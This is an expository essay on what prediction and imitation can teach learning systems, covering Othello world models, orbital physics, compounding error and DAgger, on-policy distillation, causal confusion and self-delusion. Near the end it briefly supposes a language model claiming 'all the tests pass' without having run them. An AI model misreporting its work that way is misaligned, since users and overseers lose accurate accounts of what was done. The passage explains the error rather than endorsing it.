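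A network trained to predict text can still gain from knowing the truth. When a text names Australia's capital, "Canberra" is almost certain in a geography textbook and less so in a careless quiz answer, so the network lowers its loss by representing both the fact and the kind of writer who gets it wrong. This partly answers Sutton. But when the context suggests a mistaken writer, the same objective trains the network to predict the mistake.

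The loss is also an average over all tokens, which limits the abilities a model will learn in practice. Once the product of two primes has appeared in a text, its factors have no entropy left, so any failure to predict them adds to the divergence. But if one token in a billion is such a factor and adds 10 bits of loss, a perfect ability to factor would improve the average loss by a hundred-millionth of a bit. A network of limited size gains far more from slightly better guesses about common words. When log-perplexity on the same text falls from one model to the next, as it has at OpenAI, the divergence must have fallen, but this doesn't show which abilities improved.

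A model's total loss on a text, in bits, is also the approximate size of the text when compressed using that model. Arithmetic coding stores a token to which the model assigns probability $Q$ in about $-\log_2 Q$ bits, because a receiver with the same model needs only the information that the model failed to predict. A million tokens with an average loss of 2 bits take up about 250 kilobytes, plus the space needed to store the model.

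This is why Sutskever connects compression with understanding. A table of a planet's positions over a century is long, but a short program can recompute it from the law of gravity, a starting position and a velocity, so finding the law is a good way to compress the table. But the training loss doesn't count the model's size, so a hundred special rules score as well as one law if they predict equally well.

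### The octopus test

In *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), two linguists argue that no amount of text is enough. Their argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and those intentions concern things outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form, such as letters on a page.
3. Form alone doesn't show which things outside language the expressions are about.

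They conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. They support the third premise with a story in which two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages by underwater telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict one speaker's replies very accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers in that person's place.

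The octopus handles small talk well. When the islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, it can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!" Later a bear attacks, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here because it cannot connect the words to objects. GPT-2, an early language model, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it the bear problem.

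The octopus argument has failed as a prediction of behaviour. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) observed that language models already gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and they rewrote the story so that the islanders might never notice the octopus. The philosophical claim is harder to dismiss, because an octopus that had read everything about coconuts still could not pick one out from a row of objects.

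The second premise has a weakness that Bender and Koller partly concede. They argue that a network trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without ever seeing a program run, could not learn to execute code, because nothing in the data shows what programs do. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which state what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are a weak form of interaction data, but say that developers would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret them.

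Learning the consequences of actions already helps a network predict the next token. In a test such as `assert add(3, 4) == 7`, a network can predict the final number by computing what the function returns, so learning what the code does lowers the loss. Lab reports and repair manuals contain similar pairs of actions and results, because their writers acted in the world and recorded some of what happened.

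Bender and Koller also point out that children don't learn a language by passively watching television. Dutch children who chose to watch German programmes, for example, didn't pick up German. This is good evidence about children, but language models have learned fluent German from text alone, so we can't infer what machines require from how children learn.

### Tying words to the world

Even a complete record of other people's contact with the world does not settle what the words refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. Four of them tie one representation to another, linking words to sensations and movements, to other words, to an understanding shared between speakers, or to entries in a database. The octopus lacks the fifth, referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it represents.

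Adding cameras does not automatically help. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network that learns to predict these recordings. The network would have far more information than a language model about how the world responds to human action. But it would still be predicting a record of other people's experience, so they regard the difference between the two as one of degree.

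Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on theories of meaning in which an internal state represents something if it meets two conditions. A chain of causes must link the state to the thing, as smoke is linked to fire, and a history of learning or selection must have given the state the function of tracking that thing. Having a function makes error possible, because the state can fail to perform it. Text provides a chain of causes, since people write about Paris partly because of what Paris is like. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models meet both conditions, particularly those trained on human preferences. When a rater checks an answer about Paris, the model's success depends on the city and not only on what others wrote about it. When a model is trained on whether its programs pass their tests, its success depends more directly on how those programs behave.

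A little contact with the world may be enough, because text already contains much of the structure. For example, "red" appears in contexts more like those of "orange" than those of "green". Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed the language model GPT-3 some colour words with the numerical codes computers use for them. GPT-3 then did well at giving codes for other colour words. It might have remembered some of these, since web pages contain many such codes. But it also learned to apply direction words in small text-based grids, even rotated ones, where memory is a less likely explanation. The best reply to the octopus test is therefore that a learner can get the relations between words from text and then attach them to the world with a few examples.

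### A board that the network never saw

A small world, such as the board game Othello, makes it easier to test whether prediction produces a model of the source. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight grid, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the discs' current colours, which a list of past moves doesn't include.

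Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a GPT network on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. They gave it only the names of the squares played, not the rules or the board. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, against 93% for an untrained network. Memorization cannot explain this result. When they removed every game with a certain opening move from the training data, about a quarter of all possible games, the error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

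They then trained a probe, a small second network that reads information from the first network's internal activity. The probe identified the state of each square with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% when it read an untrained network. Since a probe can find information that a network never uses, Li and colleagues also altered the activity until the probe's output changed for one square. The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. This worked even for boards that legal play cannot produce.

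Later work has mostly strengthened the result. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a much simpler probe works if it looks for "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the board layout. Still, a probe might do well from cues such as who last played on a square and how long ago, without anything calculating which discs have changed colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how much of a probe's success such cues can explain, and concludes that the evidence for a learned board is strongest when the probe looks for "mine" and "theirs".

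The board these networks learn is also incomplete. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) further trained Othello networks to output the whole board. The output boards often contained errors but frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board, so the networks had often recovered enough of the position to predict legal moves.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced this to the training signal. The next prediction does not directly train the network to represent a square that has no effect on the next legal moves, but training does so indirectly, because later predictions draw on the same internal activity and because the network uses the same weights throughout the game. They found that networks represent such squares less well than the others, but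 better than chance.

What a predictor learns also depends on who made the moves. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) explains that next-token training on strong players' chess games doesn't separate illegal moves from terrible ones, because strong players avoid both. When Li and colleagues trained their network on championship Othello games, its error rate rose to 5.17%, probably in part because it had far fewer games to learn from.

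### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a network would learn the law behind planets' paths from the paths themselves. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million sequences of planetary positions and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

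They then trained the network further to output the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. They used a program that searches for formulas to fit a set of numbers, and it found a different nonsensical formula for the network's answers in each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

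Part of the failure came from how the network received its data. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out that Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each a separate token. Neighbouring positions were therefore as unrelated as any two words at the start of training, and the network never learned an accurate map of space. Liu and colleagues used simpler simulated orbits and supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding noise during training to keep errors from building up.

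The network's representation then depended on how many past positions it received. With 100 positions, it represented the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it represented the force better than the ellipse, with an $R^2$ of 0.999 for the force. The first representation resembles Johannes Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and the second resembles Newton's account of them in terms of force. The Keplerian network predicted better because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise.

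A general-purpose network can learn to represent Newtonian forces, but low prediction error wasn't enough to make it do so. Liu and colleagues had to restrict its input, and they chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs no more. Someone looking for an unknown law would have less information to guide that choice.

### What text carries and what it leaves out

A language model has an advantage over these planetary networks because textbooks state Newton's law. The model can learn the law from people who found it and use it to predict worked examples. Text conveys this kind of knowledge well, including theories, reported facts, test results, and written procedures. It could also have conveyed the Tukanoan recipe for bitter manioc.

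Text conveys a cook's instructions better than the cook's manual skill. A recipe can include the instruction to grate the root, but it usually omits how hard to press and how to adjust when the root slips. Video and motion recordings can capture some of this. Writers also leave out what every reader knows. Bender and Koller mention four-legged dogs, which are common although the phrase is rare. Writers often omit failed attempts too, so a finished patch may not show the three its author tried first.

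Local facts, such as where a company keeps its backups, are missing from a model's training because, as Sutton argued, nobody can put them all in ahead of time. The model has to get them from its context or by checking for itself.

New facts are the hardest thing to learn by predicting text. By combining what people have written, a model can sometimes correctly predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run. But two theories can both match everything in the written record and still give different predictions for the next experiment. For example, Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law give the same path for a lone planet around its sun, but only Newton's law gives the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine.

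## Why errors grow when an imitator acts on its own

In training, every example starts from a situation the demonstrator was in, so a bad prediction by the imitator doesn't change where the next example starts. When the imitator acts on its own, each step starts where its last one ended. A mistake can therefore take it into a situation that no demonstrator was ever in, where it is more likely to make another, a problem researchers call compounding error.

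The problem dates back to the earliest work on learned driving. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau trained a small neural network to steer a vehicle from camera images, using images and steering angles recorded while he drove. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a simpler version in a video game. A person drives a kart around a track, and a program fits a linear rule that turns each screen image into a steering angle. The rule predicts the person's steering well, even on recordings kept out of training, so it hasn't just memorised its examples. But when the rule steers, the kart still leaves the track three or four times a lap. More recordings don't help, because a good driver stays near the middle of the road and rarely shows what to do at the edge.

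### How fast the errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and the imitator departs from the expert's action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, measured in the situations that the expert visits. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for instance 0 on a path and 1 off it. Until its first slip, the imitator has done exactly what the expert would have done, so there is no extra cost. The chance that the first slip comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and it can spoil that step and all the later ones, $T-t+1$ in total. Adding up the possibilities gives

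$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1) \;=\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; \varepsilon T^2$$

A walker who has a one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping off a path at each step, and can't get back, spends an average of 4.9 steps off the path over 100 steps. Over 200 steps the average is 18.8, nearly four times as many, and over 1,000 steps it is 368. A walker with the same chance of slipping who steps straight back averages only 0.1, 0.2 and 1 steps off the path over those distances.

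*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that the extra cost does grow quadratically on some tasks, so the bound can't be improved in general. It also gives a better bound for tasks where mistakes are easy to recover from. If a wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, which grows only linearly with the length of the task.

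The better bound holds only when $\varepsilon$ is the slip rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches. A kart driver that has only seen good laps may have a tiny slip rate in the middle of the road and a very high one at the edge. Both the expert and the learner must be able to recover from there.

### Letting the learner make its own mistakes

Ross and Bagnell's first remedy was to train a separate policy for every step. The first policy takes the first step, the expert takes over, and the second policy learns from what the expert does next. Each policy then trains on the situations it will really meet, but a drive around a track would need thousands of policies. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell replaced this with a practical method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

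1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task, and a program records every situation it gets into.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken.
4. The developers add the labelled situations to all the earlier data and retrain the learner on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that performs best.

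If the learner drifts towards the edge of the road, the next round of training includes examples of how the expert would steer back. Ross and colleagues tested this method, DAgger, on a racing track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

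They also trained a controller for *Super Mario Bros.*, using as the expert a planning program that could simulate the game's future. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so a plain imitator that ended up right against one had no example to follow and often stayed there. Controllers trained by DAgger got stuck too, but the planner then labeled those positions with the action it would take, and the controllers learned to get out.

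A DAgger learner needs its own experience, because its mistakes determine which situations the expert labels, but it doesn't need a reward. It learns without being told whether the kart fell or how far Mario got. Experience and reward are easy to confuse because reinforcement learning provides both. A learner can therefore acquire much of the ability to recover from its own mistakes just by practicing with a teacher. As Bagnell points out, nobody learns to drive "simply by watching someone else do it", and the learner must try and receive corrections.

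DAgger is demanding for the expert, who has to say what they would do in situations they would normally avoid. The learner must also be capable of following the advice. Bagnell describes a drone that learned by this method to fly through dense forest almost as well as a human pilot. In many of its remaining crashes, the drone dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and hit it sideways while dodging the next one. Its controller had no memory, so no label from the expert could have taught it to avoid a tree it could no longer see.

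### The same idea for language models

A language model that learns from a teacher's finished answers has the same problem as the kart driver who has only seen good laps. On-policy distillation addresses it much as DAgger does, by having the student write and the teacher rate each token. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, acknowledges DAgger's influence. It compares ordinary distillation to watching a chess grandmaster, whose positions a novice will rarely reach, and reinforcement learning to playing without a coach and being told only who won. On-policy distillation is like having a coach who grades each of the novice's own moves.

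One of its examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because they melt, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It didn't penalise the wrong final answer, because that followed predictably from the earlier tokens.

Such detailed feedback can save much computation. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the developers of Qwen3, a family of Chinese models. After ordinary distillation, their student model solved 55.0% of the problems from AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of processor time. On-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 hours. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab started with a student that had copied solutions to 400,000 problems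 and scored 60%. On-policy distillation on about 77,000 problems raised its score to 70%. The company estimated that reaching that score by copying alone would take about two million problems. These comparisons leave out the computation used to train the teacher.

By 2026 the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 were all using the method, but it is less dependable than these figures suggest. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that had improved through reinforcement learning, using its own earlier version as the teacher. The student returned almost exactly to its former level. Training with a larger teacher from the same family lowered it to the same level, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student. A teacher's score is therefore a poor guide to what a student will learn from it.

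The teachers that helped most had learned something new, often through reward. Zhang and colleagues repeated one comparison with two seven-billion-parameter teachers, the second produced by giving the first further reinforcement learning. The student's score on AIME problems rose from 25.0% to 32.8% with the second teacher, but only to 27.1% with the first.

Li and colleagues also found that the teacher's signal gets less reliable further into a long answer. DAgger relies on an expert who knows what to do wherever the learner ends up, but a teacher model judging the twenty-thousandth token of a confused solution may be working from text unlike anything in its training data. Training the student on situations it reaches itself therefore moves part of the distribution shift from the student to the teacher.

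### When length stops mattering

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the slip rate as given. Foster and colleagues asked how low an imitator can get it with a certain number of demonstrations, and their answer is much more favourable to imitation. It applies to learners that minimise log loss, as language models do in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. If the expert always acts in the same way in the same situation, the expected shortfall in reward is, up to a constant factor, at most

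$$R\,\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the highest possible total reward, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among. The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula, so with 1,000 demonstrations and a $\log|\Pi|$ of 10, the shortfall is about 1% of $R$ whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000.

A longer task offers more chances to slip, but each demonstration also contains more examples. A thousand walks of 100 steps provide 100,000 examples, and a thousand walks of 10,000 steps provide ten million. If the same rule applies at every step, the slip rate per step can be a hundred times lower on the longer walk, so the chance of slipping at least once stays the same. A walker who can't return after a slip still loses more steps on a longer walk, but the share of steps lost doesn't grow.

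The quadratic bound still holds for any fixed slip rate, but this shows that the slip rate needn't stay fixed. It also means that DAgger has no general advantage in how many demonstrations it needs, as long as the expert's policy is among those available to the learner.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on language models. They improved a model by reinforcement learning and used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model, so the student was certainly capable of reproducing the teacher's behavior. On an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers was enough for the student to match the teacher, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. When the fine-tuning data came from sources the student could not fully reproduce, such as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the student fell well short.

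A small student can struggle to learn from a large teacher's demonstrations even when errors don't compound. Suppose the teacher solves a problem in one leap 999 times out of a thousand, and works through it in small steps the other time. If the student can manage only the small steps, it can use only about one demonstration in a thousand, although all of them are correct. Zhang and colleagues proved that in such cases the number of demonstrations needed can grow in proportion to the rarity of the usable ones, even if the whole task is a single step. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own small steps and the teacher rates them. This helps if the ratings track correctness, or if the student can't act on the teacher's other preferences, such as for short answers, anyway.

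These experiments make it doubtful that compounding error is the main reason on-policy distillation helps with mathematics. But the teacher and student started from the same model, so the student probably seldom encountered text that was unfamiliar to it. The tasks were also self-contained, whereas a coding agent that works for hours in a project full of its own earlier edits has many more ways to end up in unfamiliar situations.

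### LeCun's formula

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued that compounding error dooms language models altogether. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes his reasoning. Suppose every token has a probability $e$ of taking an answer outside the set of correct answers. If the errors are independent, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

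$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

LeCun concluded that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens would be correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens only 0.004% of the time.

Let $e_t$ be the chance that token $t$ makes a correct answer impossible, given that one was still possible before it. The chance of a correct answer is then exactly the product of all the terms $(1-e_t)$, whether or not the errors are independent. To get exponential decay in the number of tokens, LeCun also has to assume that $e_t$ stays at about the same level throughout, and this assumption is the weak point of his argument.

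*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the assumption that every token carries the same risk of error. Grammar and context almost completely determine most tokens, and only a few involve a real decision. If ten tokens in a thousand-token answer each carry a 1% risk and the others carry almost none, the answer is correct about 90% of the time. Accuracy therefore decays more slowly, but it still decays, because longer tasks usually involve more decisions.

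The more serious mistake is to treat every wrong token as fatal. A model may write that seven times eight is 54, notice the error two lines later and still finish with the right answer. Suppose it goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step and, once wrong, finds and repairs the error with probability 0.2 at each step. In the long run it is wrong for a share

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.2}\approx 4.8\%$$

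of the time. Its chance of being right at the end settles near 95%, however long the answer is. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, also accepts the algebra and identifies the question as whether errors are in fact independent and unrecoverable.

*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Dropping the assumption doesn't necessarily help the model, though. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a process in which earlier errors stay in the text and make later ones more likely. If the failure rate starts at $q$ and the effect of earlier errors has strength $c$, the rate at step $t$ is about $q(1+c)^{t-1}$. With $q=0.001$ and $c=0.05$, it climbs to 12.5% by the hundredth step, which is worse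 than LeCun's constant rate. The formula illustrates the problem and isn't based on measurements, but it shows that a model must repair its errors to escape the decay, since it isn't enough for the errors to be related.

Language models can correct some errors partway through a solution. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted errors into models' partly finished solutions to mathematics problems. Every model they tested corrected some of the errors, including models whose developers hadn't advertised training them to do so. One wrote "Wait a minute, let me double-check that" before fixing its calculation. All except DeepSeek-R1, which had gone through extensive reinforcement learning, still lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. One model is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning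 adds. The results for the others suggest that imitation already gives models some ability to recover, perhaps because people sometimes correct themselves in writing.

A contributor to the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that an answer can leave the training distribution without being false or incoherent. A comparison by Zhang and colleagues supports this. They found that a small model trained on a large DeepSeek model's answers differed from it much more in style than in accuracy. How often the two models used the word "wait" differed by 29 percentage points, but their accuracy on AIME problems differed by only about five.

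LeCun's formula is still a fair warning about actions that can't be undone. An agent that takes 100 such actions, each with a 1% chance of disaster, will get through all of them only 37% of the time. An agent writing text can usually correct a mistake in a later sentence, but one driving a car can't undo a collision.

### Cars and robots

Errors are harder to avoid when an imitator controls a physical machine. A language model often chooses exactly the token the expert would have chosen, but a steering angle or joint force can take any value in a range, so an imitator is almost always slightly off. Foster and colleagues' result doesn't apply to such actions, because it requires the learner to match the expert in a sense that isn't achievable there.

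Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that an imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves. This can happen when the expert and the imitator both follow smooth rules without complicated randomness. For example, if the imitator's badly judged corrections enlarge a deviation by 10% at each step, an error of a tenth of a millimetre becomes about 1.4 metres after 100 steps.

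The proof uses two systems that look alike in recordings of their experts. Each expert's corrections keep its own system steady but would destabilise the other. A learner that did nothing would be safe in both, since disturbances die away, but it wouldn't be imitating the expert. A learner that copies the corrections has to guess which system it is in, and a wrong guess makes small errors grow. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing and sending random commands both produced larger errors at first, but eventually did better than every imitator Simchowitz and colleagues had trained.

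The result applies to every method that learns only from the expert's recordings, including reinforcement learning on recorded data. Adding rewards to the recordings therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the learner still lacks information about how the system responds to actions the expert didn't take.

Robot developers have found ways to partly avoid the problem without interaction. One is action chunking, in which the robot carries out a short sequence of actions, say eight, before it looks again. Another is a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise. Both fall outside the proof's assumptions, and both did better than plain behaviour cloning in the simulation. Developers can also collect more varied demonstrations, and if these spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, even plain behaviour cloning avoids the growth in error. Pomerleau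 made artificial examples for his driving network as early as 1989.

Varied demonstrations are hardest to get where a mistake would be dangerous. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), Waymo's researchers trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities and sorted their test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation did well in the easier scenarios, which the recordings covered thoroughly. They then combined imitation with reinforcement learning in simulation, using a simple reward that penalised collisions and leaving the road. This reduced failures in the most difficult scenarios by more than 38%.

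People rarely drive into near-collisions, so recordings contain few examples of how to get out of one. DAgger would need an expert to label thousands of near-collisions. A simulator can check automatically whether two cars have touched, so the policy can practise without the expert. The human recordings remained useful because a policy learns very little about normal driving from a reward for avoiding crashes. The gain also depends on how closely the simulator matches real traffic, and the researchers measured it only in simulation.

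$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, is a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. It learns first from demonstrations and then from its own attempts at tasks on real robots. When an attempt goes wrong, a person can take control and show the robot how to recover, much as in DAgger. People also mark whether each attempt succeeded, and a second network learns from these marks to predict how much longer the robot will need to finish from a given situation.

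The training method uses these predictions to judge individual actions. If an action leaves the robot closer to success than the network predicted, the program labels it as good. The robot's policy then trains on all the labeled data, good and bad, and developers prompt it for good actions when the robot is in use. The policy still learns by imitation, but the results of the robot's own attempts determine what it imitates.

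On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The company had one robot make espresso drinks for 13 hours and another fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These gains come from practice, human corrections and learned judgements of success together, so they don't show how much reward would add for a robot that already had extensive human corrections. Reward does have a practical advantage in long runs like these, because a person can grade a finished drink much faster than they can label every movement used to make it.

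## Whether watching can replace acting

An imitator can fail because small errors compound, but it can also fail because it has learned the right actions for the wrong reasons. In that case, copying the recordings more accurately may not help. A recording shows what a demonstrator did but usually not why, so the learner may tie an action to the wrong cause or overlook that the demonstrator had information it lacks.

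### Copying the brake light

A learner that imitates can mistake something that accompanies the right action for its cause, an error researchers call causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings but is useless when a pedestrian steps into the road. An identical network whose images leave out the dashboard has to rely on the road, and it drives well.

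The mistake barely shows up in the recordings. Suppose the driver brakes once in every 1,000 video frames and holds the pedal down for 50 of them. The brake light shows what the driver did a moment earlier, so the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, which makes the rule 99.8% accurate. Yet a car that follows it will never brake, because the light is off at the start and only braking turns it on.

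De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in Atari video games by adding a symbol to the screen that showed the player's previous action. In Pong, networks that saw the symbol predicted the expert's moves better on recordings kept out of training but scored worse when they played. De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment with a realistic driving game. A network that received the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator's driving better than one without it, but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

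*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) explains that the misleading clue is often the learner's own last action. In most recordings people keep doing what they were just doing, so repeating the last action is a good prediction. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists other cases, including cars that stay stopped because stopped cars in the recordings usually did, and robots that tie their movements to the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. It calls the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning" because nobody has shown that a fix for one case carries over to another. It also notes that some researchers attribute the problem to distribution shift instead. The two explanations are compatible, since the brake-light rule does no harm until the network's own driving changes when the light comes on.

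De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to train one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, and then find out which subset to use. They either asked an expert about situations where different subsets led to different actions, or let the network try the task with different subsets and compared the total rewards. On two simple control tasks, tens of trial runs recovered most of the lost performance. In the Atari games, only the trial runs worked.

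The method in *Fighting Copycat Agents* needs no trial runs because the previous action is already known to be the misleading input. A learner can therefore avoid causal confusion by watching alone if someone tells it what to ignore. Otherwise, it can sometimes find out from a few attempts of its own.

### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

An imitator can also go wrong even after learning a demonstrator's behaviour perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The recordings show which box was opened and what was inside, but not what the demonstrator knew.

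Let $\theta$ be the number of the box with the prize and $a$ the number of the box someone opens. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, so the demonstrator opens each box half the time. A perfect imitator therefore picks one at random. Suppose it picks box 1 and then predicts what is inside, treating its choice like any other choice in the recordings. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{P(a=1\mid\theta=1)\,P(\theta=1)}{\sum_{\theta}P(a=1\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)}=\frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12+0\times\frac12}=1$$

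The imitator is now certain that it will find the prize, although the true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The calculation would be correct if the demonstrator had chosen the box, because the position of the prize would have caused the choice. But the imitator picked the box at random, so its pick is not evidence of where the prize is.

To remove the error, the imitator has to treat its action as an intervention, meaning a value that someone sets from outside. The notation for this is $do(a)$. An intervention cuts the link from $\theta$ to $a$, so the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ drops out of the calculation and the belief about the prize stays where it was:

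$$P(\theta=1\mid do(a=1))=P(\theta=1)=\tfrac12$$

$$P(\text{prize}\mid do(a=1))=\sum_\theta P(\text{prize}\mid\theta,\,a=1)\,P(\theta)=1\times\tfrac12+0\times\tfrac12=\tfrac12$$

The imitator can still learn from what it finds in the box. It just can't learn anything from having chosen it.

The delusion can even outweigh contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues describe five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss divides by three the odds that machine 3, rather than any particular other machine, is the best. But if the imitator treats its own choice as an expert's, it also multiplies those odds by six, so its probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 20% to 33%. If it instead treats the choice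 as an intervention, the probability falls to about 8%.

Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 plays with each method. In one run, an imitator that treated its own choices as evidence played the same bad machine 19 times and won five times. All three imitators that treated their choices as interventions ended up mostly playing the best machine.

A language model trained only on human text can make the same error. Someone who writes "all the tests pass" has usually run the tests. A model that writes this without running them may continue as if it had, because in its training data the sentence was good evidence that the tests had been run. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to matter little when the surrounding text already reveals what the writer knew, and to matter a lot when the text is ambiguous and the model can't find out more. They illustrate the danger with an imagined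 conversation about a restaurant menu but didn't measure how often real models make the error.

More demonstrations would not help, because what the demonstrator knew is missing from all of them. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the learner act and then asking an expert who knows the answer what they would have done. This resembles DAgger, but DAgger adds little once a learner can predict the expert exactly, whereas a learner that lacks the expert's knowledge still needs the correction. In the box example, practice would also be enough, even without training by reward. A learner that opened boxes at random and trained itself to predict their contents would find the prize half the time and learn the right probability.

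*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats both failures as effects of a hidden common cause. The position of the prize determines both the demonstrator's choice and what the opened box contains. A hazard on the road makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. A learner with a correct causal model could avoid both mistakes.

### Why a robust agent needs a causal model

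A causal model specifies which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities, so it can predict what will happen if someone changes one of them. Correlations alone can't do this. A falling barometer often precedes rain, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring rain.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that adapts well to enough distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model. The proof treats each shift as an intervention on the environment. The agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. If the regret is at most $\delta$ after every shift in a large set, then one can reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility from its decisions. The model is exact when $\delta$ is zero, and for small $\delta$ its errors are at most proportional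 to $\delta$.

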